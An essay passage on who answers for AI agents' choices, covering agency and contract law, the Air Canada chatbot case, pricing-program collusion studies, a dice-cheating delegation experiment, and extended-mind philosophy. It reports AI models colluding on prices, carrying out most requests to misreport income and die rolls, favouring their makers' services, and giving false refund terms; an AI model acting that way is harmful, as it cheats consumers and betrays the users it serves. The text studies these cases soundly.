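Their robot had only its reward to guide it, whereas today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A model asked to plan the move may well warn about the vase. But the evidence that models act on such knowledge is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models were much better at meeting unstated requirements about format than unstated requirements that applied only in particular circumstances, like the one about the vase.

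Running a business depends heavily on implied terms of this sort. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites reports of a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude manage a small shop. Claude let customers persuade it to sell things at a loss, turned down an offer with a 567% markup, and began hoarding tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks and drinks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the same test might now go much better. The failures are still instructive, because few human shopkeepers would need to be told not to stock that fridge with tungsten cubes.

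An employee also owes the company loyalty. If Tom bought worse desks from his sister's shop because it was hers, he would break a legal duty even if he stayed within the budget. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's account of agents lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should train AI to follow them. Such training seems needed, since Catal and colleagues found that most of the company-linked models they tested favoured their own companies' services when writing code.

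*AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law generally treats human agency as a relation between one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the developer of the agent and the user all shape what an AI agent does. If Tom chooses the colour of the desks, Nadia can ask him why, but if an AI agent chooses it, the preference may have come from a company she has never dealt with.

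For these reasons, Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law to AI directly. They would instead use it to identify harms to prevent, partly by technical means. For instance, a supplier's ordering system could refuse any order above a set limit, which would be more dependable than threatening an agent with punishment.

### Who answers for an automated choice

Lawmakers have mostly avoided asking whether software has learned to act like an employee. In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts rules for international trade, approved the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated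 systems as tools with no will of their own. The user need not know about the individual operations, and her actual state of mind doesn't matter.

Suppose Nadia replaces Tom with a purchasing program, and it orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten. Under the Model Law, the order is the company's, but what the company owes depends on other rules, such as those on mistakes. An optional article would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. A supplier who receives an order for 1,000 chairs from a ten-person firm should probably ask whether it is a mistake. If the program had ordered ten chairs and only chosen the color, green, Nadia would have to pay.

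The Model Law also encourages businesses to agree on their own rules for surprises. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

American law leaves more to judges. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, which lets courts decide whether it is. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* predicts that many disputes will depend on whether the user's delegation covered the particular item, price or substitute that the agent chose.

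The tool view had some success in a different area of law in August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped in users' password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction. A district court had granted an injunction against Perplexity in March because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court lifted the injunction, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal computer fraud law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court had not faced the question before and limited its answer to the facts presented. The ruling concerns who accessed the site, so it doesn't decide whose choice it was if the assistant picked the wrong product.

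An article in JOLT Digest proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's task shares her right of access, but only for that task and for acts necessary or incidental to it. A platform could defeat the presumption by showing that the access served the provider's interests rather than the user's.

Companies that deal with the public through AI can less easily deny responsibility for what it does. The British competition authority (CMA, 2026) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent.

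*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's real policy, stated on another page of the website, ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

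A Chinese court reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. A user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university. According to Sixth Tone, the system invented a campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan for the mistake. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports the court's view that the promise did not express the provider's intent, and that AI cannot act as anyone's agent or representative.

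The two decisions can be reconciled. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own fares, whereas the Chinese developer provided a general service that nobody was using to offer compensation. Both cases also depended on fault. The Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, while the Chinese court found no such failing by the developer.

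Air Canada therefore had to answer for a statement that no employee chose and that its own policy contradicted. The practical reasons are that the airline had decided to use the chatbot, benefited from it and could have checked its answers, while Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. These reasons apply whether or not the airline wanted the answer, approved it or knew about it. So a defender of the tool view can't infer from the damages that the answer was Air Canada's own in any of those ways, just as paying for the dented car wouldn't make Nadia the one who drove into it.

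## Pricing algorithms, dice reports and unintended results

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer whether or not anyone at the airline wanted the chatbot to give it. Criminal guilt and everyday blame usually depend more on what a person intended. Someone who gives a machine a goal intends to reach that goal, but it is harder to say whether they also intend the steps the machine takes.

### Two bombers and a petrol station

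In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman compares two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory and knows the blast will also kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots foresee the deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them.

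Bratman explains the difference by how an intention shapes a person's later thinking. Terror Bomber has to figure out how to kill the children, perhaps by learning when the school is full. He has to reject other plans that would get in the way, such as a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. If the children move, he has to change his target. Strategic Bomber does none of this. If the school emptied overnight, he would bomb the factory as planned.

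Bratman also points out that plans are partial when people make them. Someone can decide in March to visit her sister in August and leave the choice of train until July. The decision already guides her, because she knows she will need a ticket and can't accept work for that week.

Suppose Leila owns a petrol station on a road with one competitor. She tells her pricing program to maximize profit and never looks at how it does so. The program ends up matching the other station's high prices. Leila's plan didn't specify how to maximize profit, and the program filled in that part, so a defender of the tool view might say the completed plan, including the matching, is hers.

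But in Bratman's examples, the same person makes the plan and fills it in, so each new step starts to guide the rest of her thinking. The matching can't guide Leila's thinking while she doesn't know about it. She won't turn down an offer because it would disturb the matching, or try to restore it if it stops. By Bratman's test, she intends to profit by using the program, but she doesn't intend the matching.

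If she later learns about the matching and leaves the program running, she foresees the matching. If she then rejects a cheaper program because it wouldn't match prices, she has begun to rely on the matching and now intends it.

Few people who want a result would accept any means of getting it. The man with the outcome pump wanted his mother out of the burning building, but he didn't intend the explosion, and Leila would be horrified if her program found a way to contaminate her competitor's fuel. The objection that she intended "whatever works" from the start is more convincing when applied to an owner who would accept anything.

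Criminal law recognizes several grades between intending a result and knowing nothing about it. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, a person acts purposely if the result is her conscious aim. She acts knowingly if she is practically certain it will happen, and recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Terror Bomber kills the children purposely, and Strategic Bomber kills them knowingly. A pilot who suspected a school was nearby and bombed without checking would be reckless.

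Leila is none of these if the risk of high matched prices never occurred to her. She is at most negligent, which means she should have been aware of the risk. It becomes harder to believe that she was unaware of it as more people learn what pricing programs can do.

### How programs learned to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sold a product that cost 1 to make. Two firms competing for a single round would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. In each period, each program picked one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93. The programs could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

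The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two might have charged in the previous period, and a column for every price it could charge next. That makes 225 × 15, or 3,375 entries, each an estimate of the long-run profit from one choice. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row).

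Here α is how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is how much future profit counts. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, an entry of 6.00 would rise to 6.06 if its price earned a profit of 0.33 and led to a row whose best entry was 6.40. The programs at first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. If two prices tied, the program chose the lower one.

Despite this rule, prices rose. On a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit under monopoly, the programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on the settings. They still overcharged substantially when three or four of them competed.

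With typical settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, or 97 years for a station that changed its price once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and then both prices gradually climbed back. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered much less, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish each other.

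Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and got similarly high prices, on average about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also saw the same response to a forced price cut. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which is hard to explain as punishment for cheating on a cartel. When the researchers stopped the learning and paired programs from different training runs, four-fifths of the overcharging disappeared.

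*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that the best strategy for exploiting its partner would have raised each program's profits by 17.5% on average, but the programs had stopped experimenting before reaching that strategy. The paper also cites work by Asker and colleagues on short-sighted programs. If these programs calculate after each round what every other price would have earned, their prices fall to the competitive level.

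This second finding is good evidence for the gap-filling view, because an owner could ask for profit in the same words and get high or low prices depending on how her program learns. It also complicates the question of what Leila intended. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the program may contain no scheme of punishment for her to have intended.

### A few words in a prompt

Language models don't need long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into nearly the same simulated market, with instructions in everyday English. Every agent's top priority was to maximize the user's long-run profit. One version of the prompt added an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other added encouragement to try risky or aggressive options and a reminder that undercutting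 a competitor usually increases sales volume.

The researchers ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods each. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. The first produced substantially higher prices than the second, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with this prompt correctly answered that lower prices sell more. The general pattern held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

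The agents wrote plans for the next period, some of which mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the simulation. The agent set substantially higher prices than before.

An owner who used the first prompt would have chosen nearly monopolistic profits over lower ones without realizing it, since neither prompt mentions cooperating with competitors. But she could find out more easily than the owner of a Q-learning program, because the agents' plans are in English, whereas the Q-learning table is 3,375 numbers. She would still have to read a lot, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, about one in 370, mentioned a price war.

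### What the law looks for

Even if Leila knew about the high prices and welcomed them, she would probably not be breaking American antitrust law. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that the algorithmic cases in US courts so far have depended on an agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

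Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". He focuses on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, even if a model designed the pricing rule. He was mainly concerned with competitors who feed confidential data into the same system, each understanding that the data will influence the others' prices. Their case is much easier than Leila's because they know about the arrangement that makes the prices suspicious. No court has yet tested this approach in a criminal case, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*.

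The best-known civil case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage helped landlords fix prices by pooling their private data. In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to use only rental data at least 12 months old and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that one landlord, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million in penalties to settle related claims.

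New York has gone further by writing grades of intent into a law about rent-setting software. *Senate Bill S7882* (New York State Senate, 2025) makes it illegal to "knowingly or with reckless disregard" help landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software that coordinates them. Rosen explains in *Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) that the same test applies to landlords who set rents. A landlord who suspected what the software was doing and kept using it could therefore break the law without wanting to fix prices. The law took effect in December 2025, but PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of it. According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts free speech.

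California considered an even broader test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one draft would have covered some users of shared pricing algorithms who "should know" certain facts about them, which is closer to negligence. The law that took effect in January 2026 instead creates liability for those who coerce others into adopting an algorithm's prices, as Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) explains. Businesses that use their own pricing software are unaffected, according to a legislative analysis cited in Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), so Leila's program would be lawful there too.

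### Ten rolls of a die

Leila may really not know what her program does. Other people may choose a vague goal to avoid asking for something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments with a common test of cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. An honest report paid 35 cents, while falsely reporting ten sixes paid 60.

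Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who or what made the reports | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of earlier reports | About 50% |
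| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

Each of the dial's seven settings set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until it reached that total. A participant could therefore get false reports without specifying any false numbers.

The highest setting shows that a vague instruction can express a very specific intention. The only way to earn the maximum of 60 cents was to report ten sixes, so the program could follow "maximize profit" in only one way. If it had reported the true rolls instead, a participant who chose that setting would have thought it had failed, so by Bratman's test the false reports were part of her plan. Leila's goal is different. A petrol station can increase its profit in many honest ways, so her asking for profit is little evidence that she wants her prices to match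 her competitor's.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that the vaguer methods let people cheat with less moral discomfort because they don't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. The order of the results fits this explanation well, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously.

The share of honest participants depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as fully honest, so someone choosing at random would pick it about 14% of the time, which is almost exactly the share of participants who did. Choosing one of the three sets of examples at random would produce 33% honesty. But random choice can't explain everything, because only one in six people choosing at random among the dial's dishonest settings would cheat as much as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence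 can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the participants who cheated with the dial did so. Köbis and colleagues also found that their main results held when they measured the size of the reported numbers instead of the share of honest participants.

Vagueness can't explain the drop from 95% to 75% either, because participants who wrote rules had to spell out every lie. Delegating seems to have made some people less honest even when their instructions were explicit. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected vaguer methods to attract more of them, but about half delegated with every method. So although people cheated more when the method was vague, there is no sign that they delegated for the sake of that vagueness. Questions about guilt and other moral emotions also showed no clear pattern, so the idea that vague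 goals make people feel better about cheating is still a guess.

### Whether the agent refuses

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% said they had asked for any cheating, which was similar to the result with the rules. In the dice task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, about taxes, they asked for only slightly more from machines.

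The agents' responses differed more. In the dice task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. In the tax task, agents reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 carried out 61% of requests to declare nothing, compared with 26% for people, but both declared the full income in 35% of cases. The difference came from people who hid only part of the income, which GPT-4 seldom did.

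A human assistant's reluctance can make the person giving instructions notice what she is asking for. Most models in the study showed no such reluctance. In the dice task, Llama 3.3 cheated fully in 79% of cases, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98%. Adding a flat ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but someone has to foresee a particular form of cheating to ban it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well refuse more often.

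### Blame for side effects

People sometimes call a harmful result intentional even when they don't see it as anyone's purpose. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. Of the people who heard this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When others heard a version in which the programme would help the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

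The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so people's judgments about intention seem to depend partly on whether the result is bad. If Leila learned that her program was overcharging drivers and said she only cared about profit, many people would probably say she overcharged them intentionally. If the program reduced queues instead, few would give her credit.

Knobe's result doesn't show that the chairman aimed at the harm, and by Bratman's test he did not. The result also applies only to people who know what will happen. The chairman went ahead after being told to expect the harm, but Leila has been told nothing. A survey that described her program's methods and made clear that she didn't know about them would be a better guide to how people would judge her.

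### The programmer's state of mind

A court in Singapore had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by another company, Quoine. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. The exchange's software then bought the currency ether for some customers, to close out trades they had made with borrowed money. B2C2's program sold it to them for about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

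In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Because no one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, who had written the program. He had set a default price of 10 bitcoin in case the program lacked enough market data. The majority asked whether he had known, at any time up to the trades, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. It found that he had not, and Quoine lost its appeal on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

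The majority's approach works well for a program like Boonen's, which does only what its code sets out. He chose the number 10 and knew when the program would use it, so his thoughts at the time are relevant evidence. The programmer of a Q-learning system chooses α and δ but no prices, and may know nothing about petrol. Her thoughts would show only that she wanted the program to learn. If Leila used a general language model, its developers would know even less about her station. Mance's question could still be put to Leila the next morning, when she saw the prices.

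### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that changes its own rules through experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so in some cases it would be unfair to blame anyone.

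Critics reply that using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. If Leila had let an untrained dog loose on her forecourt, she couldn't escape blame by saying she didn't know whom it would bite. This reply is good when the user knows what kind of harm to expect, but weaker when even the kind of harm is a surprise, as overcharging by independent programs was to many people before 2020. Daniel Tigard, who denies that there is a responsibility gap, argues that holding people responsible includes more than blaming them for what they foresaw. We can also ask Leila to explain what happened and to change the program, and she can reasonably do both.

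In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that a person can have meaningful control over a machine without approving each of its actions. Their first condition, tracking, is that the machine's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their second condition, tracing, is that at least one of those people should understand what the machine can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for it.

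Suppose Leila wants profit but would never knowingly overcharge a driver who has no other station within reach. If her program raises prices during a storm that closes the other station, it tracks her interest in profit but not her concern for such drivers. By this standard she lacks full control of the program, even though she set its goal and can switch it off at any time. She would have more control over a less profitable program that kept prices down in storms.

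Tracking is less helpful if Leila cares only about profit. The program then responds perfectly to her reasons, and the stranded drivers still pay too much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that her control is still not meaningful, because the program does not respond to moral reasons that she ought to care about. This seems right as a standard for safe machines, but it no longer measures whether the result is her own.

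For that narrower question, it helps to vary Leila's reasons and her wording separately. Fish and colleagues' two prompts gave the agents the same top priority, but changing the advice that followed it changed prices substantially. If Leila would regard the two prompts as the same request, the difference in price doesn't come from any reason of hers. If prices stayed the same when she reworded her request but fell when she added that stranded drivers should pay the normal price, she would have much better grounds for calling the prices her own.

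## AI tools as part of the user's mind

In every example so far, including Leila and her pricing program, the person and the machine were separate. But some philosophers argue that a tool can become part of its user's mind. If so, the tool's search could be as much the user's own as searching her memory for a name.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known defence of the idea that tools can be part of the user's mind. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to pick the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when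 part of it happens on a screen. They say the same of a Scrabble player who shuffles her tiles to look for a word.

### Otto's notebook

The main example in Clark and Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too.

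Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it complicates every explanation of what he does and gains nothing, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would.

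Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They think the first three features certainly matter but have doubts about the fourth.

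### A calculator, an assistant and a planner

Suppose Ruth has three tools on her phone: a calculator, an assistant that remembers what she tells it, and a planner that works out how to do things she has never done.

A user might always have a calculator with her, be able to open it in a second and never doubt its answers. But if she has never multiplied 37 by 48, she has not previously accepted that the answer is 1,776.

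The assistant comes closest to Otto's notebook. Last spring Ruth told it that her sister can't eat walnuts, and today it reminds her. The fact meets the fourth condition, because Ruth accepted it then and the assistant stored it as a result. The assistant may also have inferred from her bookings that she likes to travel early. If nobody has ever asked her about this, the inference fails the fourth condition, even though it is stored in the same memory.

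Ruth asks the planner how to celebrate her sister's birthday, and it proposes a weekend on the coast with four old school friends. She can't have accepted this plan in the past, because it did not exist until she asked. Otto's notebook only returned what he had put in, whereas the planner chose the place, the length of the stay and the guests, which Ruth had not specified.

| Condition | Calculator | Assistant recalling a fact from Ruth | Planner with a new plan |
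|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly there and used | Yes | Yes | Only if she seldom plans without it |
| Easy to get at | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically trusted | Yes | Usually | Only if she doesn't check |
| Accepted in the past | Not for a new sum | Yes | No |

Clark and Chalmers wrote the four conditions for beliefs, not for activities such as multiplying. A person doesn't need to have accepted an answer before working it out, so a calculator she always carries could fail the last condition and still belong to her basic cognitive resources, as Clark and Chalmers suggest. The planner's failure therefore shows that the plan for a weekend on the coast was not already one of Ruth's beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether the planning was hers.

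### Whether to keep past endorsement

Clark and Chalmers doubt the fourth condition because people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Ruth may know the colour of her neighbour's door without having thought about it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the definition might leave out history and consider only how the information functions for the person now.

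Without the fourth condition, it is hard to limit what counts as a person's beliefs. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers wrote that the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people with a smartphone now fit that description. If the first three conditions were enough, such a person would already believe millions of things she has never heard of.

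A newly generated plan raises a further difficulty, because the planner might suggest a dinner at home if Ruth asked again. If she believed in its plan before she asked, it is unclear which of the two plans she believed in. A calculator avoids this difficulty because it gives the same answer each time it does the same calculation.

A weaker form of the condition seems worth keeping for beliefs, requiring that the information got there through the person's own learning, whether or not she noticed. That would admit the neighbour's door and exclude the unread web page. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), a defence of AI as part of its users' minds, has no such condition and instead proposes three criteria: the person and the system adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it stands in for, and each affects the other. It challenges opponents to name something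 specific and testable that a system meeting all three would still lack. How the information got there is a reasonable candidate, since one can check whether Ruth ever told the assistant about the walnuts.

### Being connected and being a part

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. They parody the idea with a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them, while thoughts have meaning of their own.

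Clark replied that the pencil doesn't have to think, any more than a single brain cell does. The whole system has to think, and the outside part has to play the right role in it. This is a good answer for Otto, because the argument depends on what the notebook does for him, not merely on his having it. The objection is much stronger against someone who says her planner must be part of her because she uses it every day.

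Some philosophers accept that people think with the help of their surroundings but deny that the surroundings are part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this view embedded cognition. These philosophers can agree with those who count Otto's notebook as part of his mind about everything he does with it, and still disagree about where his mind ends. For the same reason, calling a tool part of Ruth's mind doesn't by itself give her any more control over what it returns.

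### When trust is a mistake

The third condition is a problem for AI tools because users often shouldn't trust them automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that automatic endorsement is the main way human-AI teams go wrong. A person who uses a language model well therefore checks its output, so the model is "consulted, not extended". The paper instead uses the term "AI extenders", from work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold in 2019, which doesn't require automatic trust. It warns that such tools may weaken the ability they extend, make users dependent and be used to manipulate them.

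People don't always trust their memories either. Inga might go back to check that she locked the door, and nobody would conclude that her memory isn't part of her mind. Errors also don't rule out extension. Clark and Chalmers imagine a version of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and they say he has a false belief. So the condition could require only that the user trusts the tool unless she has a reason to doubt it. Someone who checks every plan because plans in general are unreliable would still fail this condition.

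Treating a tool as part of its user's mind is more awkward when the tool serves somebody else. Catal and colleagues found that several models favoured their own makers' services when writing code. If Ruth's planner did the same with hotels, and it were part of her mind, she would be biased toward a hotel company she had never heard of. It seems more accurate to say that the company has influenced her. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they don't give a definite answer. But they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, if a company secretly altered Ruth's planner, that would be more like tampering with her memory than updating a product.

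### Clark on generative AI

Clark later applied the idea to generative AI in a 2025 essay. He argued that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, which take in resources from outside the body, and that people will have to get better at judging what to trust. He noted that human Go players began to make more original moves after programs had surpassed them, which is good evidence that AI need not make people less inventive. But the players made those moves themselves, so the example shows that they learned from the programs' searches, not that those searches were their own.

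In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says that information stored outside the brain counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. He expects people to get used to this idea as they extend their minds with more personalized AI. This claim is about stored information, so it fits the assistant that remembers the walnuts better than the planner. According to New Scientist, Clark doesn't regard extending the mind as good or bad in itself, but he worries about people relying on online services that then become unavailable.

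In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider language models that look things up in outside documents before they answer. They ask whether one such system, Digital Andy, which draws on philosophical material without further training, might itself be an extended system. Here the model is in Otto's position and the documents are its notebook.

Critics have questioned whether "extension" is the right word for what generative tools do. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes "midtended" instead, because the tool contributes while a person writing or drawing is still forming her intention. Ruth, for example, had no weekend in mind for the planner to extend. In a newsletter post, *Reclaim your extended mind*, a writer who works with AI agents every day finds that they meet Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions but not the fourth, because the writer doesn't check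 everything the agents produce. This is one person's experience, but it shows how easily people can trust a tool's output without having endorsed it.

### What users feel is theirs

If people experienced AI tools as part of their own thinking, they might feel that the results were theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022, they asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard alone and made three with text from GPT-3, an early language model. For one of the three, they could change up to 30 words of the text; for another, they chose from three texts; and for the last, they had to accept the text as it was. They then uploaded the postcards to a website and filled in the author's name themselves.

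When asked who should own each text, participants leaned toward the AI for all three kinds of assisted postcard. Editing or choosing the text made no clear difference, although a sample of 30 could easily miss a small one. Choosing one of three texts, as the Queen chose one of three stamp designs, didn't make people feel that the postcard was theirs. Those who felt more in control tended to feel more ownership. Although people generally didn't feel that they owned the assisted texts, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author for each kind of postcard. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

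People may have left the AI uncredited largely because the author field was blank. In December 2022 the researchers gave 96 other people finished postcards and a list of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 named it. When the same people received a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha, 79 credited Sasha. They felt slightly more ownership when they thought the writer was a machine, which suggests that some saw it as a tool. One person in the first study called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". But nobody had been on the trip or was sending the card to a friend, so people might behave differently when they have something of their own to say.

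Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked at memory as well as felt ownership. Three groups of 18 people wrote essays, one with a language model, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person did this in three sessions while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The language model group reported the least ownership of their essays, had trouble quoting them accurately and showed the weakest connections between brain areas. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched from the model to no tools or the reverse.

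Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into *Your Brain on ChatGPT* because the experiment was so small. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants, and they found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. People who used a search engine quoted as well as those who used nothing, so relying on a tool was not enough to impair quoting. The ability to repeat a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone understood the argument.

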